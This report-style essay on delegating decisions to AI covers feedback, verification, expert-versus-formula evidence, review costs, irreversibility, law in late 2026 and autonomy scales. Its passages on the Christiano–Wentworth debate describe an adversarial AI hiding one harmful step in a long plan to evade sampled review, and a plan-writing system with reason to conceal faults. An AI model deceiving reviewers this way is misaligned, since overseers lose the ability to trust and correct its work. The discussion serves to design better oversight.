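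Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit had both regular cues and the chance to learn them. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick stocks lack regular cues, because a stock's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. A fire commander who has never fought a fire in a skyscraper with unexpectedly damaged heat shielding may lack the chance to learn. Poker meets both conditions despite the luck involved, since skilled players get better at finding favourable bets.

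AI systems need regular cues just as people do, because the regularity has to exist in the world. A program can use fainter cues than a person can, but even a larger model can't work out a share price from the same news everyone else reads if that news doesn't contain the necessary information.

A system's chance to learn depends on how it was trained. A Go program can play more games in a day than a professional plays in a lifetime, and every game ends with a clear result. A language model that advises a city on whether to introduce a congestion charge has read far more about such charges than any planner, but most of that text is opinion, forecast and argument, with the same gaps as the evidence its writers had. If no city ever found out what would have happened without its charge, the model can't have read about it. The model can still learn from reading, as a chess player does from studying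 other people's games, but the amount it has read isn't evidence that it has had much practice.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and neither they nor their clients can easily tell where the skill ends. Confidence is a poor guide, because it often depends on how consistent the available information is rather than how good it is. The same caution is sensible with an AI system that writes equally fluent answers to questions it handles well and questions it handles badly. Researchers can measure how well a system's stated confidence matches its results, but only on questions that have recorded answers.

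### Why progress follows cheap checking

The quality of feedback also affects which skills AI systems acquire in the first place. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He calls this "verifier's law" and names five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

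1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict corresponds closely to the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, so that some count as better than others.

Speed and scale matter because training uses many verdicts. Suppose a training run needs a million. If a program takes one second for each and a thousand copies run at once, the checking takes 17 minutes. If a person takes ten minutes for each, it takes about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work. If each verdict means waiting a year to see how a town's traffic has changed, the run is impossible. Ranking matters because a model early in training fails nearly every hard problem, and scoring every attempt zero doesn't show which came closest.

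Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and keeps improving on them. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, so the problem meets all five conditions. People can also make a task easier to check by working on it in advance. A competition problem in mathematics becomes trivial to mark once there is an answer key, and a good set of test cases does the same for a programming exercise. An organisation can therefore move a decision towards the well-defined end by developing a better check. But a check that is easy to run and tracks the goal only loosely wastes much of the search, as the best-of-N calculation showed.

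The rapid progress in computer-checked mathematics is what verifier's law predicts. The evidence Wei offers is weaker than that. He observes that most benchmarks people have proposed for AI were easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far, but he also says that benchmarks which are hard to check struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. AI systems have also become much better at writing essays and giving advice, where developers train them on ratings from people or from other models. Cheap checking evidently speeds progress up. Where it is missing, a system may be good or bad at the task, and people have trouble finding out which. (How far skill carries over from checkable tasks to the rest is a matter for later.)

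### Whether checking is easier than producing

People can hand work to a system more capable than themselves if they can recognise good work without being able to do it. Wei's examples show that checking is much quicker than doing the work for some tasks and slower for others. A crossword takes far longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet of "only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to propose and years to test.

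Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, who both work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), disagree about which of these is typical. Christiano thinks checking is usually easier, based on everyday experience. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing one, auditors often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a program is useful to them more easily than they could write it. He considers these the relevant cases because people already delegate in them.

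In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth looks around his house at the keyboard, the carpet and the refrigerator. He believes that if he researched any one of them, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought it, he says, because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to do better. One reader replied that researching popular products usually turns up clever features he had missed. Neither of them counted how often this happens, and Wentworth concedes that doing so would take a lot of work.

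His example of a company with 100 workers is easier to analyse. Each worker makes one part, and the product fails if any part is faulty. If each part independently has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, the product fails 63 per cent of the time, and learning that it has failed raises the chance that a given worker's part was faulty from 1 per cent to only 1.6 per cent. The worker knows for certain that the product failed but learns almost nothing about his own part. The same is true of the steps in an AI system's long plan when the only feedback is whether the plan worked.

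#### The halting problem and the adversary

Wentworth's counterexample from computer science is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since a program can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can check, for every possible program, whether it will halt.

Christiano replies that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program. A reviewer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, someone who ordered a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller pile if they can't tell whether the one they received is tall enough.

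This works if the producer is trying to help. Wentworth is concerned about an adversary, who will search for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't, so that the reviewer won't send it back. To be safe, the reviewer has to correctly judge every program the adversary might submit, including those chosen to fool him.

Checking a sample of steps is much less reliable against an adversary than against a careless author. Suppose a plan has 200 steps and the reviewer checks 20 of them at random. If a careless author has made ten errors, the reviewer has a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one, and will probably then check the rest. If an adversary has hidden a single harmful step, the chance of finding it is 10 per cent. The chance is lower still if the adversary can guess which steps people tend to check.

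Christiano answers that other AI systems can help reviewers by searching for specific flaws. It is very hard to establish that a program has no security holes, but much easier to confirm a claim that a particular line contains one. He looked at results from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody had pointed it out. Wentworth doubts that this holds in general. Juries are unreliable even after hearing lawyers rebut each other's arguments, and faults that nobody can recognise would not appear in anyone's list of examples.

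Christiano suggests looking at fields where the truth eventually becomes clear. If two experts disagree about whether a program is secure, one of them can attack it. This seems the most useful point in the exchange, because it separates fields by whether somebody can settle the argument. In software and mathematics somebody usually can, so the record supports a good deal of delegation. Nobody can test a transport plan this way. A council reviewing one is closer to Wentworth's position with his refrigerator, since the most important fault may be something it never thought to look for.

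### Reviewing a plan from an AI system

Christiano's advice to send back whatever is unclear suits a council because an AI system can redraft a plan in minutes. The council can ask for a shorter plan, or for one whose forecasts are specific enough to check against a later traffic count.

The council can also give a second system the job of finding faults. A councillor can check a reported fault such as "Nurses on the night shift have no bus home from the northern hospital" against a timetable, but has no such way to check the claim that the plan leaves nobody stranded. If the second system runs out of faults to report, the plan is better than it was, but it may still have faults that neither system looks for. The lack of further reports is weaker evidence that the plan is sound if the first system had any reason to hide something, or if its training might have given it one.

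The example of the 100 workers suggests asking for checks at each stage. If the plan predicts that 5,000 drivers will switch to the bus in the first month, the council can count how many did before it orders more buses.

Review also takes time, which should be compared with the time a person would need to do the work, since an AI system's own time costs almost nothing. If a planner needs three days to check a report that she could have written in two, delegating it has slowed the work down. She may be tempted to check less carefully, but any time the city then appears to save comes from weaker review.

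### Formulas that beat experts

Seventy years of research on prediction seem to support using machines for decisions with poor feedback, despite these arguments against it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted such things as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the experts had.

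*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 such studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula better | 63 | 46% |
| No clear difference | 65 | 48% |
| Expert better | 8 | 6% |

Formulas predicted college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts, among other things, far more accurately than practitioners did. Practitioners in these noisy fields get little useful feedback. A psychologist, for example, may never learn what happened to a former patient. So if poor feedback is a reason to distrust machines, it seems to be an even better reason to distrust people.

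The formulas did better mainly because they were consistent. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. In a study by Goldberg that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of 11 test scales and used those weights to predict new cases. These predictions were almost always more accurate than the clinician's own. Suppose a clinician's underlying rule has a correlation of 0.4 with the truth, but half the variation in her ratings comes from mood and chance. Her ratings then have a correlation with the truth of only 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28.

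A formula can also use weak cues. If a test score has a correlation of 0.1 with later illness, it takes about 400 cases for the correlation to be two standard errors above zero. A program can read 400 records in a moment, while a doctor who sees 40 such patients a year would need ten years to see that many and would have to remember them all accurately.

Those 400 records must include what happened to the patients. Without outcomes, a statistician can't work out how much weight to give each cue or test whether the formula beats the doctor. Goldberg could build his imitations without outcomes because he fitted them to the clinicians' opinions. But he could show that they were better than the clinicians only because someone had independently assigned each of the 861 patients to one of the two categories. Kahneman and Klein include "a reliable and measurable criterion" among the conditions for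 building a formula, along with a body of similar cases and a low risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete.

A comparison like that of Grove and colleagues can include a study only if somebody recorded the outcomes. The 136 studies therefore come from fields where each practitioner got poor feedback but the records were good enough to use. The objection is right that slow and scattered feedback doesn't rule out using a machine, and that the expert who would otherwise decide may do worse. The choice to delegate should depend on whether anyone has recorded reliable outcomes for enough similar cases, even if the person deciding never sees them.

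Consumer lending meets that standard fairly well, and Kahneman and Klein consider replacing loan officers with formulas a clear improvement in fairness, speed and cost. But lenders' files omit the applicants they refused, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that research on formulas and experts often overlooks this. Bail data have the same gap. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence on risk scores in criminal courts and find that comparisons with judges are difficult and give mixed results.

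One common measure of such scores is the chance that a random person who goes on to offend has a higher score than a random person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. According to one of the reviews Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six scores used before trial ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on this measure, so they ranked about a third of such pairs in the wrong order. A judge can also consider things that aren't in the file, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, though some of what she notices will be irrelevant.

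The Dane County result is a recent exception to Meehl's pattern, from a study that dealt with selective labels directly. The study covers one county and one set of scores. The recommendations may have done poorly partly because of how strict the county wanted them to be, since the formula that turns scores into recommendations includes local tolerance for risk. The error rate also counts an unnecessary demand for bail as equal to a crime after release, and many people would weight them differently. The result is still good evidence against assuming that a formula will beat human judgment.

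Meehl's result doesn't help a council decide whether to introduce a congestion charge. Few cities have introduced one, they differ in size, wealth and bus service, and none can observe what would have happened without the charge. Decisions about exemptions are more promising, because a city may receive thousands of similar applications. A program that imitated officers' past decisions would at least treat similar applicants alike. But the city would have to contact people it had turned down to find out whether those decisions were right. It might ask a carer, for example, whether she still drives her neighbour to hospital.

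## Weighing stakes, reversibility and who has the right to decide

How closely a decision resembles a well-defined game, rather than open-ended policy, affects how likely an AI system is to get it right, but doesn't determine how much harm an error does or who has the right to decide. A city that finds out how often its program wrongly refuses an exemption, for example, still has to decide how much each wrong refusal matters.

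Shooting down an incoming missile is a fairly well-defined decision. The objective is to stop the missile, the operator can fire or hold fire, and the result shows within seconds. But during the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot system mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. Choosing a poem to display in a library each morning has no agreed objective and thousands of options, but a dull choice harms nobody. The library could leave the poem entirely to an AI system, while an army might want an officer to approve each launch if there is time.

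### When human review pays

Having a person review an AI system's decision is worthwhile if

cost of review < (AI error rate) × (share of errors the reviewer catches) × (loss per error).

A review is worth the average loss it prevents. Suppose a program gets 2 per cent of exemption applications wrong, a reviewer catches 60 per cent of these errors, and each error costs someone $500. A review is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = $6, which pays for 12 minutes of work at $30 an hour. If an error costs $50,000, perhaps because a family loses its home, a review is worth $600, or 20 hours of work.

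The loss from a wrong decision has to include the losses of everyone it affects. A nurse wrongly denied an exemption pays the charge to the city, so a city that counts only its own losses will review too few decisions.

How well-defined a decision is affects whether anyone can estimate how often an AI system gets it wrong. A city can check a sample of photographs to estimate how often its cameras misread number plates. But people don't agree on what would count as an error in deciding whether to have a congestion charge, so nobody can estimate an AI system's error rate on that question.

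The rule also assumes that reviewers never make things worse. If the reviewer wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the program's correct decisions, at the same $500 each, this costs 0.98 × 0.01 × 500 = $4.90 per case and leaves the review worth only $1.10. (How well people review AI decisions in practice bears on the choice of a level of autonomy, which comes next.)

Appeals can replace some review. Suppose a wrong refusal costs an applicant $50 in time and trouble if she appeals and wins, but $500 if she doesn't appeal. If 80 per cent of wrongly refused applicants appeal, the average loss falls to $140 and reviewing each case is worth $1.68. If only 20 per cent appeal, each review is worth $4.92. A city should find out how many people use its appeals process before relying on it.

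For missile defence, the main drawback of review is delay. Suppose waiting for an officer's approval lowers the chance of stopping a real missile by 5 percentage points, and each missile that gets through kills 100 people. Review then adds about 5 deaths per missile. If one in 1,000 of the objects the system is about to fire at is an airliner carrying 200 people, and the officer recognises 60 per cent of these airliners, review prevents only 0.12 deaths per target. Near a busy airport, where one in 20 targets might be an airliner, review prevents 6 deaths per target and adds 4.75. The same system could sensibly fire on its own in one place and need approval in another.

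### When waiting is worth more than checking

Even when the available evidence supports a decision, it can be a mistake to make it now. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area when the change would be permanent.

Suppose a city is considering a road through an ancient wood. The road is worth $100 million if traffic grows and loses $60 million if it doesn't, counting the value of the trees. The two outcomes are equally likely, and a traffic survey next year will show which is happening. Waiting a year reduces the gain from a useful road by $10 million.

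| Choice | If traffic grows | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a permanent road now | $100m | −$60m | $20m |
| Wait, and build only if traffic grows | $90m | $0 | $45m |
| Build now, if the city could undo it for a total loss of $5m | $100m | −$5m | $47.5m |

An AI system that compared building now with never building would recommend building, and a reviewer who checked its figures would find no mistake. The review-cost rule therefore leaves out the $25 million that the city would gain by waiting. Arrow and Fisher concluded that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should count the loss of future options as a cost of any irreversible step. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average result.

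The last row shows why reversibility matters so much for delegation. If the city could undo the project cheaply, as it could with a painted bus lane, starting now would be better than waiting. An organisation can often make a decision more reversible with little effort. For example, it can let an AI agent delete files if they stay recoverable for 30 days, which may take less work than having someone approve each deletion. But formally reversing a decision doesn't always undo its effects, as when a court overturns an eviction after the family has moved away and the children have changed schools.

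Waiting helps only if new information arrives in the meantime, so it helps least with decisions that have poor feedback. It can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient's tumour grows.

### One error in many copies

Human officials make different mistakes from one another, while copies of one AI system tend to make the same ones. The review-cost rule does not account for this because it applies to one case at a time.

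Suppose a program decides 10,000 applications and has a 2 per cent chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, there will be about 200, and almost certainly between 150 and 250. If instead there is a 2 per cent chance that a faulty update makes all 10,000 decisions wrong, the average is still 200. An appeals office that can handle 500 cases would cope easily with the independent errors but could be overwhelmed by the faulty update.

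Most real systems lie between these extremes. If n decisions each have an error probability p, and the errors in any two decisions have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the number of errors = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

With no correlation, the standard deviation in this example is 14 errors. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 141.

An error can also do more harm when many decision-makers share it. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000, so most of those refused by one lender can borrow from another. If all five lenders use the same program, one good applicant in ten can't borrow from any of them.

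However, shared errors are easier to find and fix than scattered ones. Suppose the program's 2 per cent error rate comes entirely from refusing carers who qualify. Under the rule, no application is worth reviewing at $10, because each review prevents only $6 of losses. But reviewing a random 100 of the 10,000 applications would cost $1,000 and have a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one of these refusals. The city could then correct the fault before deciding the other 9,900 cases, avoiding $99,000 in losses. On average, the sample saves about $69,000. The rule is therefore a poor guide to reviewing samples, because a sample can reveal a pattern as well as correct single cases.

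A reviewer can catch a program's mistake only if the reviewer does not share it. Two reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of errors will together catch 84 per cent if their misses are independent, but only 60 per cent if they miss the same errors. A second copy of the same AI system is a weak reviewer of the first because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

### Who has the right to decide

Besides accuracy, another reason to leave a decision with a person is authority. Some decisions belong to a particular person or body, however well somebody else could make them. Suppose a program could predict the winner of every election perfectly from surveys. Cancelling the vote would save money and put the same person in office, but most people would probably still object, because voters would lose their power to grant the office and take it away.

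The argument applies to courts and private life as well as to elections. A defendant is entitled to put his case to a judge who must listen and give reasons, and a more accurate risk score does not replace that hearing. A doctor may know better than a patient how a treatment will turn out, but a competent adult can still refuse it. The argument applies even when the stakes are trivial. A couple may want to choose the poem for their own wedding even though an AI system would choose one the guests liked more.

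In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025) bases a similar conclusion on conflicts of value. He would let a machine decide whether a tumour is cancerous once it was better at this than a doctor, because the question has a factual answer. He argues that immigration policy has no single right answer, and that much of government consists of settling conflicts between people's rights, such as one person's right to play music and a neighbour's right to quiet. He expects such judgements to remain with people.

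A reader of the essay objected that once society decides how to combine its members' values, there is probably a best answer, which AI could find more easily than people can. But the method of combining them can determine the answer. Suppose three equal groups of residents rank three policies:

- The first group prefers a congestion charge to more buses, and more buses to no change.
- The second prefers more buses to no change, and no change to a charge.
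- The third prefers no change to a charge, and a charge to more buses.

Two groups out of three prefer a charge to more buses, two prefer more buses to no change, and two prefer no change to a charge. If the city votes on two of the policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A program can calculate the result of any voting method instantly, but whoever chooses the method may be choosing the policy, so someone with the authority to make that choice must choose the method.

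#### Officials already delegate

A stronger reply to the argument from authority is that elected politicians make very few public decisions themselves. Clerks work out pensions, inspectors close restaurants, and officers decide who qualifies for an exemption. They act under rules made by others, and people can appeal their decisions. Politicians also delegate decisions with very high stakes. Since 1997 an unelected committee at the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet the government's inflation target. If that is legitimate, a program that applies a council's rules on exemptions might be too.

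Schneier accepts part of this reply. He suggests that people might work out the rules, and machines might then apply them and return the hard cases. But the program would decide which cases are hard. If it refuses a carer with high confidence, in a situation nobody foresaw when writing the rules, it won't return her case. She therefore needs a way to send it to a person herself.

Delegating to a program also differs from delegating to an official. A council can question, discipline or dismiss an official, who has reason to care about this. Punishing a program achieves nothing, so a person must answer for choosing it and for what it does. Courts in common-law countries also generally presume that an official who receives a discretionary power from parliament can't pass it on without permission, so an officer who may grant exemptions isn't automatically free to let software grant them.

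The argument from authority is therefore weaker against machines that apply rules than against machines that make them. It doesn't require people to make every decision themselves. It requires the rightful decision-maker to grant the power knowingly and to be able to take it back. (Whether AI should ever take over policy itself belongs with the discussion of open-ended decisions.)

### What people have wanted to delegate

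Surveys can show which decisions people want to keep. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked people in the United States how much of a task, chosen at random from a list of 100, they would hand over to AI. The scale ran from 1, where a person does the task alone, to 4, where an AI system does it alone. At 2 the person leads and the AI system helps, and at 3 the roles are reversed. About half the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and the rest imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it. There were 992 usable responses, about five per task for each of these two versions.

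No task averaged 3.5 or more, which would have indicated a preference for full automation. The most common answer was 2.

| Task | Version | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an important business meeting | Doing it oneself | 3.0 |
| Diagnosing flu | Asking an expert | 2.4 |
| Diagnosing cancer | Asking an expert | 2.0 |
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | Asking an expert | 1.8 |
| Reading bedtime stories to one's child | Doing it oneself | 1.8 |
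| Serving on a jury | Doing it oneself | 1.4 |

Respondents saw reading bedtime stories as less risky than scheduling a meeting, but they enjoyed it and preferred to do it themselves. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with belief in the AI system's ability, at 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for experts' tasks. Its correlation with the harm that failure would cause was only −0.11 for experts' tasks, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

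Each task received only five answers, so small differences between tasks mean little. Respondents often disagreed, especially about tasks such as cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. The survey also predates current AI systems, and Lubars and Tan expected preferences to change. If willingness to delegate to AI depends mainly on its perceived ability, it should have grown as the systems improved.

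A larger survey from 2025, *Future of Work with AI Agents* by Shao and colleagues at Stanford University, asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. They favoured automation for 46 per cent of the tasks. This shows that a general reluctance to delegate is a poor guide to what people want for a particular task. It doesn't prove that attitudes have changed, because the question was different and concerned tasks at work, where people may be glad to lose a chore.

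### The law in December 2026

Laws in the European Union and the United States depend much more on the stakes of a decision than those survey answers did, and depend little on how well defined the decision is.

#### European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore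 can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the changes would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a later draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change. The law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), written nearly a year after the proposal, reports that the GDPR changes were still being negotiated and that the existing rules remained fully in force.

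Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that has become law, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date generally doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless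 its design changes significantly. The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to some products where other EU safety laws give equivalent protection.

#### United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, sets the main rules for American federal agencies. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, employment, credit, health or public safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously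 impede critical operations.

The memorandum presumes that AI used in attack or active defence is high-impact if it could cause significant injury. It calls for agencies to arrange other oversight where a safety mechanism must act too quickly for anyone to approve it. But it excludes national security systems, so most missile defence falls under separate military rules.

Whether a use of AI is high-impact depends largely on what counts as a principal basis for a decision. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Scott Kupor (2026), director of the federal personnel office, told agencies that AI that screens or summarises job applications is, in his view, generally not high-impact, provided that an official independently reviews the underlying record and justifies the decision from it. A signature alone isn't enough, and the use is high-impact if officials in practice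 just approve the system's output.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warns that a tool can strongly influence a hiring decision and still escape the safeguards. Kupor's test addresses this because it is based on real rather than formal authority. But it is hard to apply, because agencies make and document the judgement themselves, and a busy official may read only the summary.

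#### What triggers each rule

| Rule | What triggers it | Does it matter how well defined the task is? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A fully automated decision with a serious effect on a person | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A listed use or a regulated product | Slightly: some narrow procedural tasks are exempt |
| US federal memorandum | AI output as a principal basis for a decision with serious effects | Slightly: programs that only follow human-written rules don't count as AI |

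A penalty notice for not paying the congestion charge has a legal effect on the driver, so Article 22 applies if no person takes part in issuing it, even though toll collection is the best-defined part of the scheme. Deciding whether to have a charge is far more open-ended and affects everyone in the city, but Article 22 doesn't cover it because it isn't a decision about an individual. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing a transport policy either. If a council wanted always to follow an AI system's advice on that question, the main legal obstacle would be the ordinary law on who may exercise the council's powers.

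## Choosing a level of autonomy

An organisation that can legally delegate a decision to AI still has to choose how much of it to hand over. For example, a council that grants exemptions from its congestion charge could have a program sort the applications, recommend an answer to each, grant the easy ones, or decide them all and send the council a monthly report.

### Ten levels and five roles

Many scales of autonomy descend from one for underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles that people operate from a distance with a computer's help. They listed ten ways to divide the work:

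1. The person does the whole job.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer lists the options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
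8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program judges that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose an officer is ill for a week while a program proposes to refuse 50 applications. At level 5 the applicants wait, and at level 6 they receive refusals that no officer has read. A council choosing between these levels should consider whether a delay or an unread refusal does more harm.

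Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define a scale for today's AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks. They name each level after the role left to the user. The last column illustrates each level with the example of a planner who wants a report on traffic in the city centre.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Asks for a summary of a study she has found |
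| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any task | Edits the agent's plan and keeps the bus data for herself |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | Explains which districts matter most |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or proposes a consequential step | Confirms the format that the agent has picked |
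| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off | Receives the finished report |

A consultant (level 3) has more influence than an approver (level 4), who keeps formal authority over the decision but loses much of the real authority. At level 3 the agent asks the planner what kind of report she wants, while at level 4 it has already picked one and needs only her approval.

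Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from what the agent is able to do. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. The 2026 paper *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, which adapts their levels for regulated industries, similarly treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it, so a deleted file is just as hard to recover if a manager approved the deletion.

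A level number means little unless the scale is named. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the scale above with an older one by Morris and colleagues, on which "AI as a consultant" is level 2 and the AI system contributes only when a person calls on it. On the newer scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A third scale, by Mirsky, reserves level 3 for agents that can recognise when a task exceeds their competence and hand it to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent emails and managed files by themselves but couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners. They rank only at level 2 on Mirsky's scale, although their owners were little involved in the work. A contract with a supplier should therefore specify what a person must do, and when.

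Many products also span several levels. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used public documents to assign autonomy levels to 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents were at levels 1 and 2 during setup but often ran at levels 3 to 5 afterwards, when an incoming email could trigger one with nobody watching. Some browser agents asked for approval only at risky steps such as payments.

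Setting a level for each kind of action therefore makes more sense than setting one for a whole product. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatchers that works this way. For each type of situation, the mine can let an agent suggest an action, act after approval, or take listed reversible actions on its own. The prototype is set to send anything irreversible or safety-critical to a human dispatcher.

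### Matching a task to a level

A scale lists the possible levels but doesn't say which one suits a task. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a method for teams that share their work with AI. The team rates each task on four inputs:

- Structuredness is how well-defined the task's inputs, limits and expected output are.
- Verifiability is how feasible it is to check the result.
- Consequence of error ranges from a slip that colleagues can correct to legal, financial or physical harm.
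- Demonstrated capability is how well the AI system has done on this type of task, and rises from unproven through emerging and established to mature.

Structuredness roughly covers the objective, rules and action space, and verifiability covers much of what this report calls feedback. A matrix converts the ratings into a tier. At Tier 1 a person does the work with help from AI. At Tier 2 AI does the work, and a person reviews all of it before anyone uses it. At Tier 3 a person checks only a sample afterwards, starting at 20 per cent. At Tier 4 the system works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and do occasional audits. The team can also mark a task "AI-restricted", which bars AI from it altogether.

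The following ratings are plausible for four decisions, though another team might rate them differently.

| Decision | Structuredness | Verifiability | Consequence | Capability | Result | One change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging a tested code change | High | High | Medium | Mature | Tier 3 | High consequence: Tier 2 |
| Flagging a benefit claim for a closer look | Medium | Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | High consequence: Tier 1 |
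| Setting a hospital's staffing | Medium | Medium | High | Established | Tier 1 | Emerging capability: AI-restricted |
| Choosing an industrial policy | Low | Low | High | Any | AI-restricted | Medium consequence: Tier 1 |

A code change, for example, is more consequential if it affects how users log in. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly recommends letting a coding agent write patches and propose tests but requiring independent review before anyone merges a security-sensitive change. A flag on a benefit claim has moderate consequences if it only prompts an officer to phone the claimant. If it also stops the payment, a family may miss its rent, so the program drops a tier of autonomy even though its accuracy is unchanged.

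In the hospital staffing example, the input that changes is the system's record. A program that has planned rotas well for two years may never have planned them for an emergency department, and Bara gives no credit for general ability. A government can lower the stakes of an industrial policy by first trying a small grant scheme in one region. But the goals are still disputed and the results are still hard to interpret, so officials do the work, though they may use AI to help.

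The matrix's seven rows don't cover every combination of ratings, so a team must sometimes use its judgment to pick the nearest row. In Bara's own illustration, a software team puts its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, at Tier 3. The tests are easy to verify, have low consequences and come from a system with a mature record, so they would qualify for Tier 4 if the team also considered them highly structured. The matrix also doesn't account for speed. Its limit for high-consequence tasks is Tier 2, so a person would have to approve every missile interception, even where the delay would lead to more deaths than the review prevented.

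#### Where the schemes disagree

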